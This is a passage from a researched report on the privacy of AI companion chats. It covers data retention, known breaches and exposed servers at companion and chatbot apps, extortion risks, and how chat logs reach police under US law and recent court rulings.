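Users care a lot about continuity and notice when a character forgets them. But once a message is too old to be sent along with new ones, it affects the character only if the memory summary reflects it or the software finds it by searching the history. A stronger reason to keep old chats is that people want to reread them. Some of the Reddit users that Azam and colleagues studied thought of their chats as a diary, and few people would want their diary deleted after a month.

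To investigate abuse, an operator needs the reported messages and some of the surrounding conversation, usually soon after the report. It could keep those and let the rest expire. Retention for legal defence is the hardest to limit, because an operator can't know in advance which conversation will end up in court. A family that sues over a death may need the same logs.

Suppose a user and a character exchange 100 messages a day for two years. An operator that keeps everything would then hold 73,000 messages, while one that erases messages after 30 days would hold 3,000. A thief who copied the second operator's database would get about 4% as many messages.

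The real reduction would be smaller. If backups last another 30 days, a thief who also reaches them gets up to 6,000 messages, or about 8%. An intruder who goes unnoticed for 90 days and copies new messages as they arrive gets 12,000, or about 16%. And if the operator keeps a permanent memory summary, the thief gets the most useful facts from the two years in a page or two, even if the messages themselves are deleted.

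Replika's 24-month limit would erase none of this user's 73,000 messages, because none would be old enough. In the third year, it would start erasing the oldest messages, and the log would stop growing.

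## How companion chats have been exposed in breaches

Outsiders have taken, or could have taken, companion users' data in at least six known cases since 2024. At Muah.ai, Cuties AI and MyLovely.AI, someone copied the data. In the other three cases, researchers or reporters found it on a server that anyone could reach, and nobody has established whether anyone had already stolen it. Proving theft would take further evidence, such as a copy held by a hacker or posted on a criminal forum.

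The table adds two services that don't offer companions, for comparison. Chat & Ask AI is a general chatbot app, and 302.ai connects its customers to other companies' models.

| Service | Cause | Discovery and duration | Content | Link to a person | Operator's response | Theft or misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chattee Chat and GiMe Chat | Message relay with no password | Late August 2025; open for at least three weeks | 43 million messages; over 600,000 images and videos | IP addresses, device numbers, login tokens | No reply; relay closed by 19 September | Unknown |
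| Secret Desires | Open cloud storage | 2025; duration unknown | Nearly two million images and videos | Some names, workplaces and universities | Files closed within an hour of press contact; no comment | Unknown |
| Unnamed role-play systems | Model servers with a debugging page open | March 2025; duration unknown | 952 messages in 24 hours | Only what the text gives away | Operators never identified | Unknown |
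| Muah.ai | Hacker used flaws in the website | Theft in September 2024; length of access unknown | Sexual prompts | 1.9 million email addresses | Blamed competitors | Theft certain; reports of extortion |
| Cuties AI | Breach; method unknown | March 2026; duration unknown | Prompts, links to images, a stated preference | 144,000 email addresses; display names | None reported | Data published on a hacking forum |
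| MyLovely.AI | Breach; method unknown | April 2026; duration unknown | About 113,000 explicit prompts; links to images | 106,000 email addresses; user IDs; some Discord and X names | None reported | Data described on a cybercrime forum |
| Chat & Ask AI (not a companion service) | Lax database rules | January 2026; earlier duration unknown | 300 million messages | Full histories, filed by user, for 25 million people | Fixed within hours | Researcher copied a sample; other copying unknown |
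| 302.ai (not a companion service) | Open cloud storage | October 2026; duration unknown | Over 144,000 chat logs among 17.6 million files | Some birth dates, contact details and home addresses | Took the files offline | No evidence found |

### Servers left open

Chattee Chat and GiMe Chat, two companion apps from the Hong Kong developer Imagime Interactive, sent messages through a Kafka broker, a program that relays data between other programs. Imagime had put the broker on the internet without a password. Researchers at the news site Cybernews found it and could see users' messages, photos and purchases, according to *Millions of (very) private chats exposed by two AI companion apps* (2025), by the security company Malwarebytes. Encrypting the connection would not have helped, because the broker accepted connections from anyone. Malwarebytes notes that fixing such an exposure mostly means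 changing settings, not buying anything.

Teiss' *AI girlfriend apps expose millions of private chats and images* gives the discovery date as both 28 and 29 August 2025. Cybernews told the developer on 5 September and a computer emergency response team, which coordinates responses to security incidents, on 15 September. The broker was closed by 19 September, so users' messages were open to strangers for at least three weeks, including two weeks after the developer was warned. heise's *Intimate conversations with AI chatbots were visible to everyone* dates the flaw to the end of August, but that is only when Cybernews found it.

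Search engines that list internet-connected devices had already indexed the broker, according to Daily Security Review's *AI Companion Apps Expose Millions of Intimate Messages after Unprotected Kafka Instances*, so a stranger could have found it easily. Imagime never answered Cybernews, and it isn't known to have told its users about the exposure, although many countries' laws require companies to report some breaches. While Cybernews was investigating, Chattee disappeared from Google's app store, and the developer began directing Android users to install it from elsewhere.

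Secret Desires, a chatbot and image generator for sexual role-play, left its cloud storage open, according to FindArticles' *Secret Desires AI Leak Reveals Millions of Photos* (2025), which retells a report by the news site 404 Media. Some of the files came from a discontinued face-swap feature and included pictures taken from social networks. Like Daniel Moreau in message C, the people in those pictures had no reason to think the company held anything about them.

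Codeway, the developer of Chat & Ask AI, made a subtler mistake when using Firebase, Google's platform for running mobile apps. Firebase makes it easy for a visitor to become an "authenticated" user, which means only that the system has given the visitor an identity, so the developer still has to write rules about which records each user may read. 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* reports that a researcher who goes by Harry could access the full chat histories of more than 25 million people. He copied a sample of a million messages from 60,000 of them. People had asked the app how to kill themselves painlessly and how to make methamphetamine.

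The open database also held data from Codeway's other apps, according to Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026). Hackread's *Firebase Misconfiguration Exposes 300M Messages From Chat & Ask AI Users* reports that Harry alerted Codeway on 20 January 2026 and that the company fixed all its apps within hours. The database may have been open for a long time before that.

Bondu, which makes an AI toy, also failed to limit what a logged-in visitor could read. Anyone with a Gmail account could open its web portal and read more than 50,000 children's chat logs, according to *AI Toy Company Exposes 50,000 Children's Chat Logs Due to Security Flaw* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident database.

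Cybernews found that 302.ai, a go-between through which businesses buy AI replies, had left its Microsoft cloud storage open to the public. *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that the exposed chat logs contained both sides of the conversation, with times and the name of the model. Several logs came from a prominent sex doll maker's customer-support chatbot, whose users had probably, for the most part, never heard of 302.ai. A companion service could buy its characters' replies through a similar go-between, which would then hold another copy of the messages.

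The file count in the headline of Abdullahi (2026), *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files*, is a poor measure of the harm. Most of the 22.7 terabytes of exposed data was images, video and audio, and the 144,000 chat logs made up less than 1% of the files.

### Model servers that displayed their prompts

Chats can also leak from the machine that runs the model, even if the operator's database is secure. Llama.cpp, free software for running language models on one's own computer, has a debugging page that displays the text sent to the model. Its documentation strongly advises against turning the page on in a live service. The security company UpGuard (2025) scanned the internet in March 2025 and found about 400 llama.cpp servers, including 117 where anyone could read the prompts.

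Most of those prompts were harmless. Fifty servers displayed a stock question about physics and 44 had no prompt. But three ran long erotic role-plays, and new text kept arriving on two of them. UpGuard read both servers' pages once a minute for 24 hours, without sending anything to the models, and collected 952 different messages, or about 40 an hour. It grouped them by their first 100 characters and counted 108 scenarios.

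A single captured message can reveal much more than one line of chat, because each request normally includes the recent conversation. Many of the 952 texts therefore probably repeated an earlier one with a few new lines at the end. But checking once a minute would have missed any prompt that appeared and disappeared between checks.

In WIRED's *Sex-Fantasy Chatbots Are Leaking a Constant Stream of Explicit Messages* (2025), UpGuard's research director, Greg Pollock, said the leaked data contained no usernames. He could not work out which websites the chats came from and thought individuals, not companies, were probably running the servers. Without an operator to contact, nobody could warn the users.

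### Theft and publication

Muah.ai's website offered "uncensored" AI partners for sexual chat. The hacker who breached the site told 404 Media that they had visited it as a user, thought it looked badly built, and soon found flaws that led to the database. They described the site as "a handful of open-source projects duct-taped together" (404 Media, *Hacked 'AI Girlfriend' Data Shows Prompts Describing Child Sexual Abuse*).

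Muah.ai had promised users "absolute privacy" and encrypted communication, according to Malwarebytes' *AI girlfriend site breached, user fantasies stolen* (2024). Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, still describes the site's information as encrypted while noting reports that it was hacked. Both could be true, since encryption at rest doesn't stop an intruder who gets in through the site's own software.

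The site's administrator said that the company had noticed the hack about a week before the story came out on 8 October 2024, and that competitors in the "uncensored AI industry" must have sponsored it. The hacker, whom Kotaku Australia's *AI Companion Site Hacked, Data Reveals Users Trying To Simulate Child Abuse* also quotes, said the motive was mostly curiosity.

Less is known about the two thefts in 2026. Have I Been Pwned is a website where people can check whether their email address appears in stolen data. Its page *Cuties AI Data Breach* (2026) reports that the Cuties AI data ended up on a public hacking forum and included each user's display name and stated preference for either "female or trans". Anyone with the file could sort users by that preference. The page's text dates the breach to March 2026, but its summary gives March 2025. The later date is more likely because the site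 added the data on 31 March 2026.

Have I Been Pwned's *My Lovely AI Data Breach* (2026) reports that the next month's breach at MyLovely.AI exposed about 106,000 email addresses. According to Help Net Security's *113,000 explicit prompts from AI girlfriend platform exposed*, forum posts suggest that the stolen files also held subscription details and content moderation reports.

All three thefts seem to have yielded mostly prompts, the instructions users write to create images or characters, rather than long conversations. Have I Been Pwned's *Muah.AI Data Breach* (2024) describes the stolen text as requests for images, although 404 Media also describes prompts for chatbots. Message A, the sexual fantasy, resembles the text in such a file. Messages B and C would more likely come in the middle of a long conversation, like those that passed through Imagime's broker.

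### Messages per user and prompts per account

The 43 million messages from 400,000 Chattee and GiMe users average about 107 per user, enough to reveal a good deal about someone. Individual totals may vary widely, though. If a tenth of the users wrote nine-tenths of the messages, those 40,000 people would have written about 970 each and everyone else about 12.

The purchase records suggest that use may have been about that uneven. The apps' revenue probably came to a little over $1 million, or about $2.50 per user, but one person had spent $18,000. It is also unclear whether the researchers' message count includes the characters' replies. Teiss refers to "user messages", while Daily Security Review describes messages exchanged with the characters, which would include replies. If half were replies, the average user wrote about 54 messages.

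The same calculation for Chat & Ask AI gives 12 messages per user. Companion users may well write more than people who ask a chatbot for help, but these figures can't confirm that, because the two databases may cover very different lengths of time.

In the MyLovely.AI breach, nearly 70,000 of about 113,000 explicit prompts (about 62%) had a user ID attached, so a thief could sort most of the prompts by author. The share of users who are identifiable could be different, since a few heavy users could have written most of those prompts. The thief would also need a list that matches user IDs to email addresses. The stolen files included one called "Profiles", which could be such a list. Prompts without a user ID could still identify someone if they contain a name.

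### Why an email address matters more than volume

The Muah.ai data contained the two things a blackmailer needs, a way to reach the victim and something the victim would pay to hide. Many of the email addresses appeared to be personal accounts containing real names, according to 404 Media. The site also checked that addresses were genuine at sign-up, according to the law firm Linklaters in *The muah.ai data breach*, so few of them would have been invented. A criminal can also use an address to search social networks, staff directories and older leaks for the person's employer or spouse.

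In the Chattee data, message A would instead have appeared next to an IP address and a device number. An IP address usually indicates an internet provider and a rough location, but it can change, and a household or many mobile customers may share one. Normally only the provider can match it to a subscriber. A device number changes less often, but it identifies someone only if another leak lists it with a name. Malwarebytes and Teiss both warn that criminals could make that match. They would have to do it separately for each victim, and it would fail for many. The Muah.ai breach therefore probably put more people at immediate risk, even if most of them had written only a prompt or two.

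Telling users that a leak contained "no names or emails" can reassure them too much. The files that passed through Imagime's broker included photos that users had sent to their characters, and a face can identify someone as surely as an address. The text of a chat can also identify its author. For example, a colleague of Daniel Moreau who read message C might guess who wrote it.

Malwarebytes advises people not to sign up with their usual email address or through a Google or Facebook account. An address used nowhere else would have protected a Muah.ai user better than any promise on the site, provided their prompts did not name them.

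### Extortion after Muah.ai

Reports of blackmail appeared within days of the Muah.ai story. Deccan Herald's *AI girlfriend site hacked, user fantasies stolen* attributes the claim to a single social media account. On 11 October, Malwarebytes updated its article to mention reports of extortion attempts, but said it was unclear whether they relied on what people had done on the site or only on the leaked addresses. Linklaters mentions reports that criminals had contacted IT staff and demanded access to their employers' systems. Neither Malwarebytes nor Linklaters names a victim or reproduces a demand, and both could be repeating the same post.

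The claim is plausible, though. As Linklaters argues, someone with control of a company's computers is worth far more to criminals than a few thousand dollars, and some Muah.ai users feared prison as well as embarrassment. The 2015 breach of Ashley Madison, a dating site for people seeking affairs, is also a precedent. Troy Hunt, who founded Have I Been Pwned, writes that just appearing among the site's 31 million addresses could be hugely damaging. Blackmailers later sent demands, including one for $2,500 in bitcoin.

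An extortion email does not prove that the sender has the chats. In 2026, scammers sent sexual blackmail to people whose addresses had leaked from companies such as Amtrak, Hallmark and Panera Bread, according to Malwarebytes' *Sextortion scammers are exploiting ShinyHunters data leaks*. ShinyHunters, the group that published the data, denied sending the emails. Nothing in those companies' records would have supported the threat, so the scammers were bluffing. A threat that quotes a user's own prompt is much more serious than one that only mentions the breach.

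### Prompts about children

404 Media saw Muah.ai prompts in which users tried to create chatbots that would act out the sexual abuse of children. Have I Been Pwned says that many of the image prompts described child exploitation, but it doesn't give a number. The prompts don't show what the site produced in reply.

Muah.ai's administrator said its moderators deleted all child-related chatbots. But 404 Media reported that when two people discussed an apparently underage character on the site's Discord server, a moderator told them to continue in private messages.

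UpGuard found similar material on the exposed model servers. Five of the 108 scenarios involved fictional children, some as young as seven. The sample covers one day on two servers, so it is not a reliable guide to companion users in general.

These prompts make leaked data much harder to handle responsibly. The people who wrote them may pose a danger to children, which is a reason to identify them. But the same file contains the email addresses of people who wrote only about adults, and publishing the list would expose them to blackmail and to suspicion of a crime they did not commit. Even an address attached to an abusive prompt does not prove who wrote it, because Muah.ai's email check shows only that someone with access to the inbox confirmed the account.

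After the story, 404 Media's reporter received an unusual number of messages from people who wanted the data or wanted him to look someone up in it. According to 404 Media's *Behind the Blog*, one reader believed their boyfriend was in the breach and asked how to find out whether he had used the site for "nefarious purposes". The reader had a serious reason to ask, but if the reporter had agreed, he would have been revealing a stranger's sexual history on the word of someone he couldn't verify.

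Have I Been Pwned marks the Muah.ai breach as sensitive, so individuals can look up only addresses they can prove are theirs. This stops partners and blackmailers from using the site to check on people. It also gives people who wrote abusive prompts the same warning and privacy as everyone else. Users may not expect that the owner of an internet domain can still search for addresses on that domain, so an employer could learn that an employee had signed up to Muah.ai with a work email.

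In *Weekly Update 421*, Hunt criticises people who excused the breached prompts as mere thoughts, and says that anyone in the data who was creating abuse material should be very nervous. The legal risk depends on the country and on what the person made. In the UK, making or possessing AI-generated abuse images that look like photographs is a very serious offence, according to Linklaters. The firm adds that employers could ask affected staff to come forward, but few people would admit to a possible crime. 404 Media tried to contact dozens of people in the data, and none replied.

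### Cases that nobody finds

Researchers who find an open server usually can't tell who accessed it before them, so a finding of "no evidence of theft" is weak reassurance. Cybernews found no evidence that criminals had taken the 302.ai files, but it was investigating from outside. The best evidence would be the storage system's access logs, if the company had turned them on. Imagime could perhaps have checked who had connected to its broker, but it has published nothing.

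How the cases came to light also skews the record. Researchers scanning the internet found the open servers. A hacker went to a journalist about Muah.ai, and posts on criminal forums drew attention to the two thefts in 2026. The table would probably not include a thief who quietly copied a database and used it against a few wealthy users, an employee who read customers' chats, or a company that paid a ransom and said nothing. The absence of Replika and Nomi.ai from these cases is only weak evidence that their logs are safe.

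Broader scans, not limited to companion apps, suggest that exposure is common. Hackread reports that Harry, the researcher who found the Chat & Ask AI leak, tested 200 iPhone apps and found the same Firebase flaw in 103. The OECD's *AI Apps on Apple App Store Leak Data of Millions of Users* (2026) gives a much higher count from a group called CovertLabs, 196 leaking apps out of 198, possibly because the scans counted different flaws. It also gives different totals for Chat & Ask AI, 406 million records from 18 million users, though a "record" may not be the same as a message.

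Oversecured audited 17 companion and chatbot apps and found a possible route to users' stored conversations in ten of them, according to Williams (2026), in *AI girlfriend apps exposed private chats in security audit*. In one app with more than 50 million installs, a malicious advertisement could have read the database tables that held the chats.

These findings can't be used to calculate a breach rate. Chattee and GiMe make up 0.4% of the 489 companion apps that Brigham and colleagues counted, but nobody has checked most of the others for open servers. The ten apps in which Oversecured found exploitable flaws make up 59% of its small sample, but an exploitable flaw doesn't show that anyone stole data.

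## How conversations reach the police

Police can get a user's chats by searching a seized phone or from the company. The company may spot something alarming and report the user, or police may already have a suspect and demand the logs. Most of the known cases involve ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, which are general chatbots, not companion services.

### How a company decides to report a user

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how ChatGPT conversations can reach the police. Software scans chats for signs of violence and other banned activity. When it flags a conversation, a trained reviewer reads the flagged text, the messages around it and any earlier behaviour that seems relevant. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on. A few cases go to a deeper investigation, in which staff rate the risk against set criteria and can consult mental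 health experts. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", even if the user has not mentioned a target, a weapon or a date.

None of the three invented messages would meet that threshold. Message B, about depression and HIV, might trigger a self-harm filter, but OpenAI says it responds to distress by suggesting crisis lines and other help and, in rare cases, by alerting a teenager's parents. A reviewer might still read message B and the conversation around it before deciding not to tell anyone else.

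US law can allow such reports. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally stops the companies it covers, such as email providers, from giving the contents of customers' messages to anyone else. An exception lets a company give police the relevant messages if it believes in good faith that there is an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury to any person. "Any person" includes the user, so the Act would allow a report about someone who is suicidal. The Act does not require a company to report anyone.

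US federal law requires a company that finds apparent child sexual abuse images to report them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit, but doesn't require it to search for them. A realistic AI-generated image can count as abuse material, but written role-play with a fictional child normally doesn't. The company may still ban the user for such role-play. OpenAI says its reports may include the material and information about the user, and that NCMEC reviews them and sends them to the police.

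OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 such reports for the first half of 2026, about 160 times the number of government requests for user data that OpenAI received in that period. The number of people reported is smaller, because OpenAI can file several reports about the same user or image.

### Two arrests in Florida

In May 2026, OpenAI made an emergency disclosure about a 25-year-old man in Palm Beach County, Florida. He had allegedly described to ChatGPT, over about two months, a plan to kill his ex-girlfriend and himself, including weapons he said he had bought and details of her schedule. The FBI alerted the county sheriff's office, according to Colton's *Man Flagged by ChatGPT Pleads Guilty in Stalking Case* (2026). Detectives compared the chats with anonymous messages the woman had kept, and found details that only he would have known. In August he pleaded guilty to written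 threats, aggravated stalking and a communications offence. The judge gave him eight years' probation, including two with a GPS ankle monitor.

The other case began on 26 September, when a 30-year-old woman in Bonita Springs allegedly told Claude she intended to "shoot up" the sheriff's office. Early the next morning she allegedly mentioned a new gun. Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026) quotes an arrest report saying that Anthropic's software flagged the messages and its staff reviewed them and reported her. Anthropic has not confirmed this account. Deputies arrested her at home and charged her with making a written threat. The sheriff said she had described using AI like a diary. Downing's *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office* (2026) counts hers as at least the third such conversation to reach police since August.

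The Claude case seems to rest much more heavily on the chat than the stalking case, in which the victim had kept her own evidence. Florida's law on written threats applies when someone sends a threat in a way that lets another person see it. A defence lawyer could argue that nobody else can see a diary kept with a chatbot, but human review weakens that argument because a person at the company might see any message.

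It also matters how much of a conversation the company hands over. In a Brazilian case, OpenAI told the FBI about a farmer who had allegedly discussed killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers, and the FBI passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. His lawyer, who denies his guilt, complains that OpenAI supplied only what the man typed, without ChatGPT's replies, according to Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026). The farmer spent 54 days in custody before his release in August. On a companion service, missing replies could matter even more, because the character might have started a violent scene that the user merely continued.

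OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement from July to September 2026, and that these referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo notes that the company has not said how many led to charges, which countries received them or how many it made in earlier quarters.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account the previous June. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that software had detected the account and that reviewers had then considered both banning it and referring it to the police. They banned it but did not contact the police, because they had found no "credible and imminent planning".

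O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had loosened its criteria in the months before the letter and would now refer the same account to the police. She also disclosed that the attacker had used a second account, which OpenAI found only after the attacker's name became public. The ban had evidently not kept the attacker off ChatGPT, although O'Leary didn't say in the letter when the second account was opened.

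OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for not alerting the police, according to Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late*. By then, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had asked the company to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year (Osman, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*, 2026). British Columbia has sued OpenAI and Altman, according to The Yeshiva World's *OPENAI SUED* (2026). The province's privacy commissioner also ordered OpenAI to produce documents about the shooting, and the company went to court in October to challenge the order (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026).

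### Earlier reporting and its costs

The case for earlier reporting is that OpenAI misjudged the Tumbler Ridge account after its software had found it and its staff had read the messages. Canada's justice minister, Sean Fraser, told The Logic, a Canadian news site, that there were "systemic issues" in how the company assessed whether a threat was credible and imminent. CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic, argues that restricting young people's access to chatbots would not fix this, because it wouldn't establish what a company must do when its systems detect alarming behaviour. People also tell AI companions things they tell nobody else, so an operator could hold the only warning.

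The law professor Michael Geist argues against lower thresholds for reporting users to the police in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026). He accepts that, in hindsight, a report would have been better than a ban, but thinks a low threshold would expose innocent users to police investigations. He also expects the same rule would have to apply to email, text messages and documents stored online, since technology companies handle almost everything people write.

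Even a fairly accurate process can produce many false alarms when real attackers are rare. If one in a million of Character.AI's 12 million monthly users were planning an attack, and the operator caught all 12 but also wrongly reported one in 10,000 of the others, police would receive about 1,200 mistaken reports, or 100 for every correct one. OpenAI is much more selective. Malkin's *When Conversations with AI Become Evidence* (2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 900 million, so 200 referrals in a quarter is about one for every 4.5 million users. Such a low rate keeps false alarms down but makes the company more likely to miss someone dangerous.

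Companion services would probably find this harder than OpenAI does. Much of what people write to a character is fiction, so "I'm going to kill him tonight" may be a line in a vampire story. A reviewer would need to read much of the role-play, including any sexual parts, to tell whether the threat is real.

The other objection is that monitoring deters people from seeking help. Someone with violent or suicidal thoughts may stop mentioning them to a companion if doing so might lead to a police visit. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Azam and colleagues found that some companion users felt watched and worried about staff reading their chats, but didn't measure whether this changed what people wrote. Many people in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's poll confided in AI without strongly trusting that the chats were private, so the deterrent effect may be smaller than critics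 fear. It could grow as more arrests make the news.

Geist wants companies to publish their full reporting standards and the number of disclosures they make to the authorities each year. This would help both sides, because nobody outside OpenAI can tell how often its referrals are right. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not committed to publishing error rates or referral counts by country.

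### What police can demand

The Stored Communications Act sets out what police need to obtain each kind of record from the company. The table applies these rules to a companion service, assuming the Act covers it.

| Request | What police must show | What they can get | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preservation request | Nothing to a judge | No data yet; the company keeps a copy for 90 days, renewable for another 90 | Nothing, unless police return with one of the demands below |
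| Subpoena | Relevance to an investigation, normally without a judge's approval | Name, address, login times, IP addresses, payment details | That a particular person pays for an AI girlfriend, and when they use it |
| Court order | Specific facts that make it reasonable to think the records are relevant and material | Other records that are not content | Detailed activity, perhaps including which characters the person uses |
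| Warrant | Probable cause, to a judge | Content | Messages, photos, voice recordings and replies |
| Emergency request | An urgent danger of death or serious injury | Whatever the company agrees is necessary | Anything from an address to recent chats |

A list of characters looks like an ordinary activity record, but a character's name can reveal the same fantasy as message A. A user could reasonably argue that the list is content and that police need a warrant for it.

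The Act's text also lets police get some stored messages with a subpoena or a court order if they notify the user. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court held this unconstitutional in a case about email. That court's rulings bind only the federal courts in four states, but large companies generally follow this one elsewhere. OpenAI's policy on government requests (2026) requires a warrant or its equivalent before the company gives US police the content of chats. The company also notifies users before handing over their data, unless the law forbids this or there are exceptional circumstances such as an emergency.

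Police can send a company a preservation request, which asks it to keep a user's records until a warrant arrives. If the user then deletes a message, the company still has its copy. OpenAI's policy says that the company may not keep the records without such a request, so police have a reason to send one early.

### Whether the Act covers a companion service

Congress wrote the Act with two kinds of company in mind. An electronic communication service lets people send and receive messages, as Gmail does. A remote computing service stores or processes data for the public, as an online file storage service does. A companion service doesn't fit neatly into either category.

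Google carries a Gmail message to the person it's addressed to. A message to an AI companion goes to the operator, whose own software reads and answers it, so the operator looks more like the recipient than the carrier. Courts have often ruled that a website doesn't become a communication service just because customers send it information. In 2005, for example, a federal court in New York held that the Stored Communications Act didn't cover JetBlue, which had shared passengers' booking data.

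The better argument for coverage is that the operator stores and processes the chats on the user's behalf. However, the Act protects content held by a remote computing service only if the company has no authority to access it for purposes other than storage or processing. Character.AI's and Nomi's policies let the companies train on chats with no general opt-out, and a court might treat that as authority to access the chats for another purpose. If so, the operators that claim the broadest rights over chats would be the most free to give them to police. An operator or user could reply that training improves the processing the user asked for.

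Even if the Act applies, it lets a company disclose a message with the consent of its intended recipient, so an operator that counts as the recipient could give that consent itself. The Act much more clearly protects messages between users, which Linky.AI, Persona.AI and Fantasy.AI allow, because the operator only carries them.

If the Act doesn't apply, an operator could voluntarily give chats to the police without an emergency, limited mainly by its own privacy policy and consumer law. Police could also try to get the content with an ordinary subpoena. OpenAI and Anthropic both follow the Act's categories when they handle requests, so whether the Act applies may matter most for small operators that have never dealt with a police request. Without the Act, their users would have to rely on the Constitution for protection.

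### The third-party doctrine, Carpenter and Chatrie

The Fourth Amendment bars unreasonable searches by the government and usually requires police to get a warrant. It doesn't restrain private companies, so it normally doesn't apply when an operator reads its own logs and reports what it finds.

For decades, the Fourth Amendment also gave little protection to records held by companies, because under the third-party doctrine people lose its protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine to bank records in 1976 and to the phone numbers a person dials in 1979. If the doctrine applied fully to companion chats, the Constitution would not require a warrant for them.

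In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court refused to extend the third-party doctrine to a phone's location history. Police had obtained 127 days of one man's records from phone companies without a warrant. The Court held that they needed one because the records showed the whole of his movements and his phone produced them automatically.

*Chatrie v. United States*, decided in June 2026, went further. Police investigating a credit union robbery had used a geofence warrant, which requires a company to identify the phones that were near a place at a particular time. The government argued that Google's users had given up their privacy by sharing their location with the company. The Court held by six votes to three that getting the data was a search, and sent the case back to a lower court to decide whether the warrant was reasonable.

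Suarez and Mieczkowski's *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) explains why the ruling, which never mentions AI, matters for chats. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the Court, compared location history to "a personal journal" and to emails, documents and photographs that people regard as their own even when Google stores them. She also rejected the idea that people give up their rights by using ordinary phone services. A companion chat is much more like a journal than location history is.

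### Whether police need a warrant for chats

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, argues that the Constitution already requires a warrant for chat logs. It compares them to letters and emails, which can reveal a person's health, politics or plans to leave an abusive partner. The EFF also wants AI companies to promise to fight bulk demands in court, warn users before complying, and regularly publish the number of requests they receive.

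The contrary argument is that a companion company receives its users' messages, whereas an email provider carries them to someone else. The customer in *Warshak* used his email provider to reach other people. A companion user writes to the company's own product and has accepted a policy that allows staff to review chats and the company to train on them. On this view, the chat is like a statement to a bank, or a secret told to an acquaintance who is free to repeat it to the police. Federal courts have often rejected privacy claims over Google searches under the third-party doctrine, according to Suarez and Mieczkowski. Colorado's Supreme Court recognised a privacy interest in search history in 2023, but it relied on the state's constitution.

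*Chatrie* weakens this argument considerably. Google collected its users' location data itself, rather than carrying it to someone else for them, and the Court still held that users kept their rights. The reasoning about journals and documents also applies naturally to chats. But the decision concerned location, and the Supreme Court has not ruled on prompts. A court could still treat companion chats differently because the user deliberately wrote each message to the company's software.

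An operator's marketing could affect whether the Fourth Amendment protects a user's conversations, because the amendment protects expectations of privacy that society regards as reasonable. Replika's App Store listing calls conversations private, which would help a user in court, but the prosecution could point out that the policy users accept lists authorities among the possible recipients of their data.

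For now, prosecutors usually get a warrant anyway. In June 2026, a federal judge in Manhattan refused to block a warrant for the ChatGPT records of a man accused of securities fraud, and left any claim of legal privilege over particular messages for later. Police with a warrant seldom need to win the argument about the third-party doctrine. The argument matters more when they use only a subpoena, or when the warrant covers people they don't suspect.

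### The first known warrant for ChatGPT prompts

In October 2025, a court in Maine unsealed the first known federal warrant for ChatGPT data. Homeland Security investigators were looking for the administrator of several child abuse sites on the dark web. The administrator told an undercover agent about using ChatGPT and shared some prompts and replies, none of which concerned the crimes. One prompt was a question about what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*, and one reply was a humorous poem in the style of Donald Trump, according to Gizmodo's *DHS Asks OpenAI to Unmask User Behind ChatGPT Prompts*.

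Accounts differ on what the government asked OpenAI for. Gizmodo reports that investigators didn't ask the company to identify the user, because they thought they already knew who he was. Pfefferkorn writes in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* that the warrant sought names, addresses and payment data as well as the user's other conversations. Both accounts rely on reporting by Forbes. OpenAI apparently responded with a spreadsheet, but its contents are not public.

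Pfefferkorn, a surveillance law specialist at Stanford, considers this warrant properly limited because it described one specific prompt and two long, distinctive replies, which could hardly have come from more than one account. She worries about what she calls reverse prompt warrants, which would require a company to identify everyone who had typed about a certain subject. Police have already used similar warrants for Google searches. Someone who searches for a street address might be an arsonist, but might also be a party guest or a pizza driver.

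Such a warrant could be especially harmful on a companion service. A demand for everyone who had discussed an abortion, or had acted out a particular crime with a character, would produce a list of people who had done nothing illegal, and the operator would have to search everyone's intimate conversations to compile it. OpenAI's policy requires police to identify the account unambiguously, which should exclude most demands of this kind unless a court orders otherwise.

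### How many requests companies receive

OpenAI and Anthropic publish counts of government requests. The figures in brackets show how many led to a disclosure, where the companies report this.

| Company and period | Account data | Chat content | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 (43) | 13 (10) | 1 (1) |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 (146) | 75 (62) | 10 (1) |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
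| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 (7) | 2 (2) | 0 |

Government requests to OpenAI rose about elevenfold in 18 months, from 71 to 794, while ChatGPT's user base grew much more slowly. The number is still very small for such a widely used service. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI gave governments the content of 84 accounts.

These counts leave out much of what reaches the authorities. They exclude chats that police find on phones and national security demands, which US law lets companies report only in broad ranges (0 to 249 for OpenAI in the second half of 2025). They also seem to exclude OpenAI's own referrals, since they count government requests. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals in three months, after receiving 146 requests for content in the previous six months. A ChatGPT user's messages may therefore be more likely to reach police because OpenAI reported them than because police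 requested them.

### What is known about companion services

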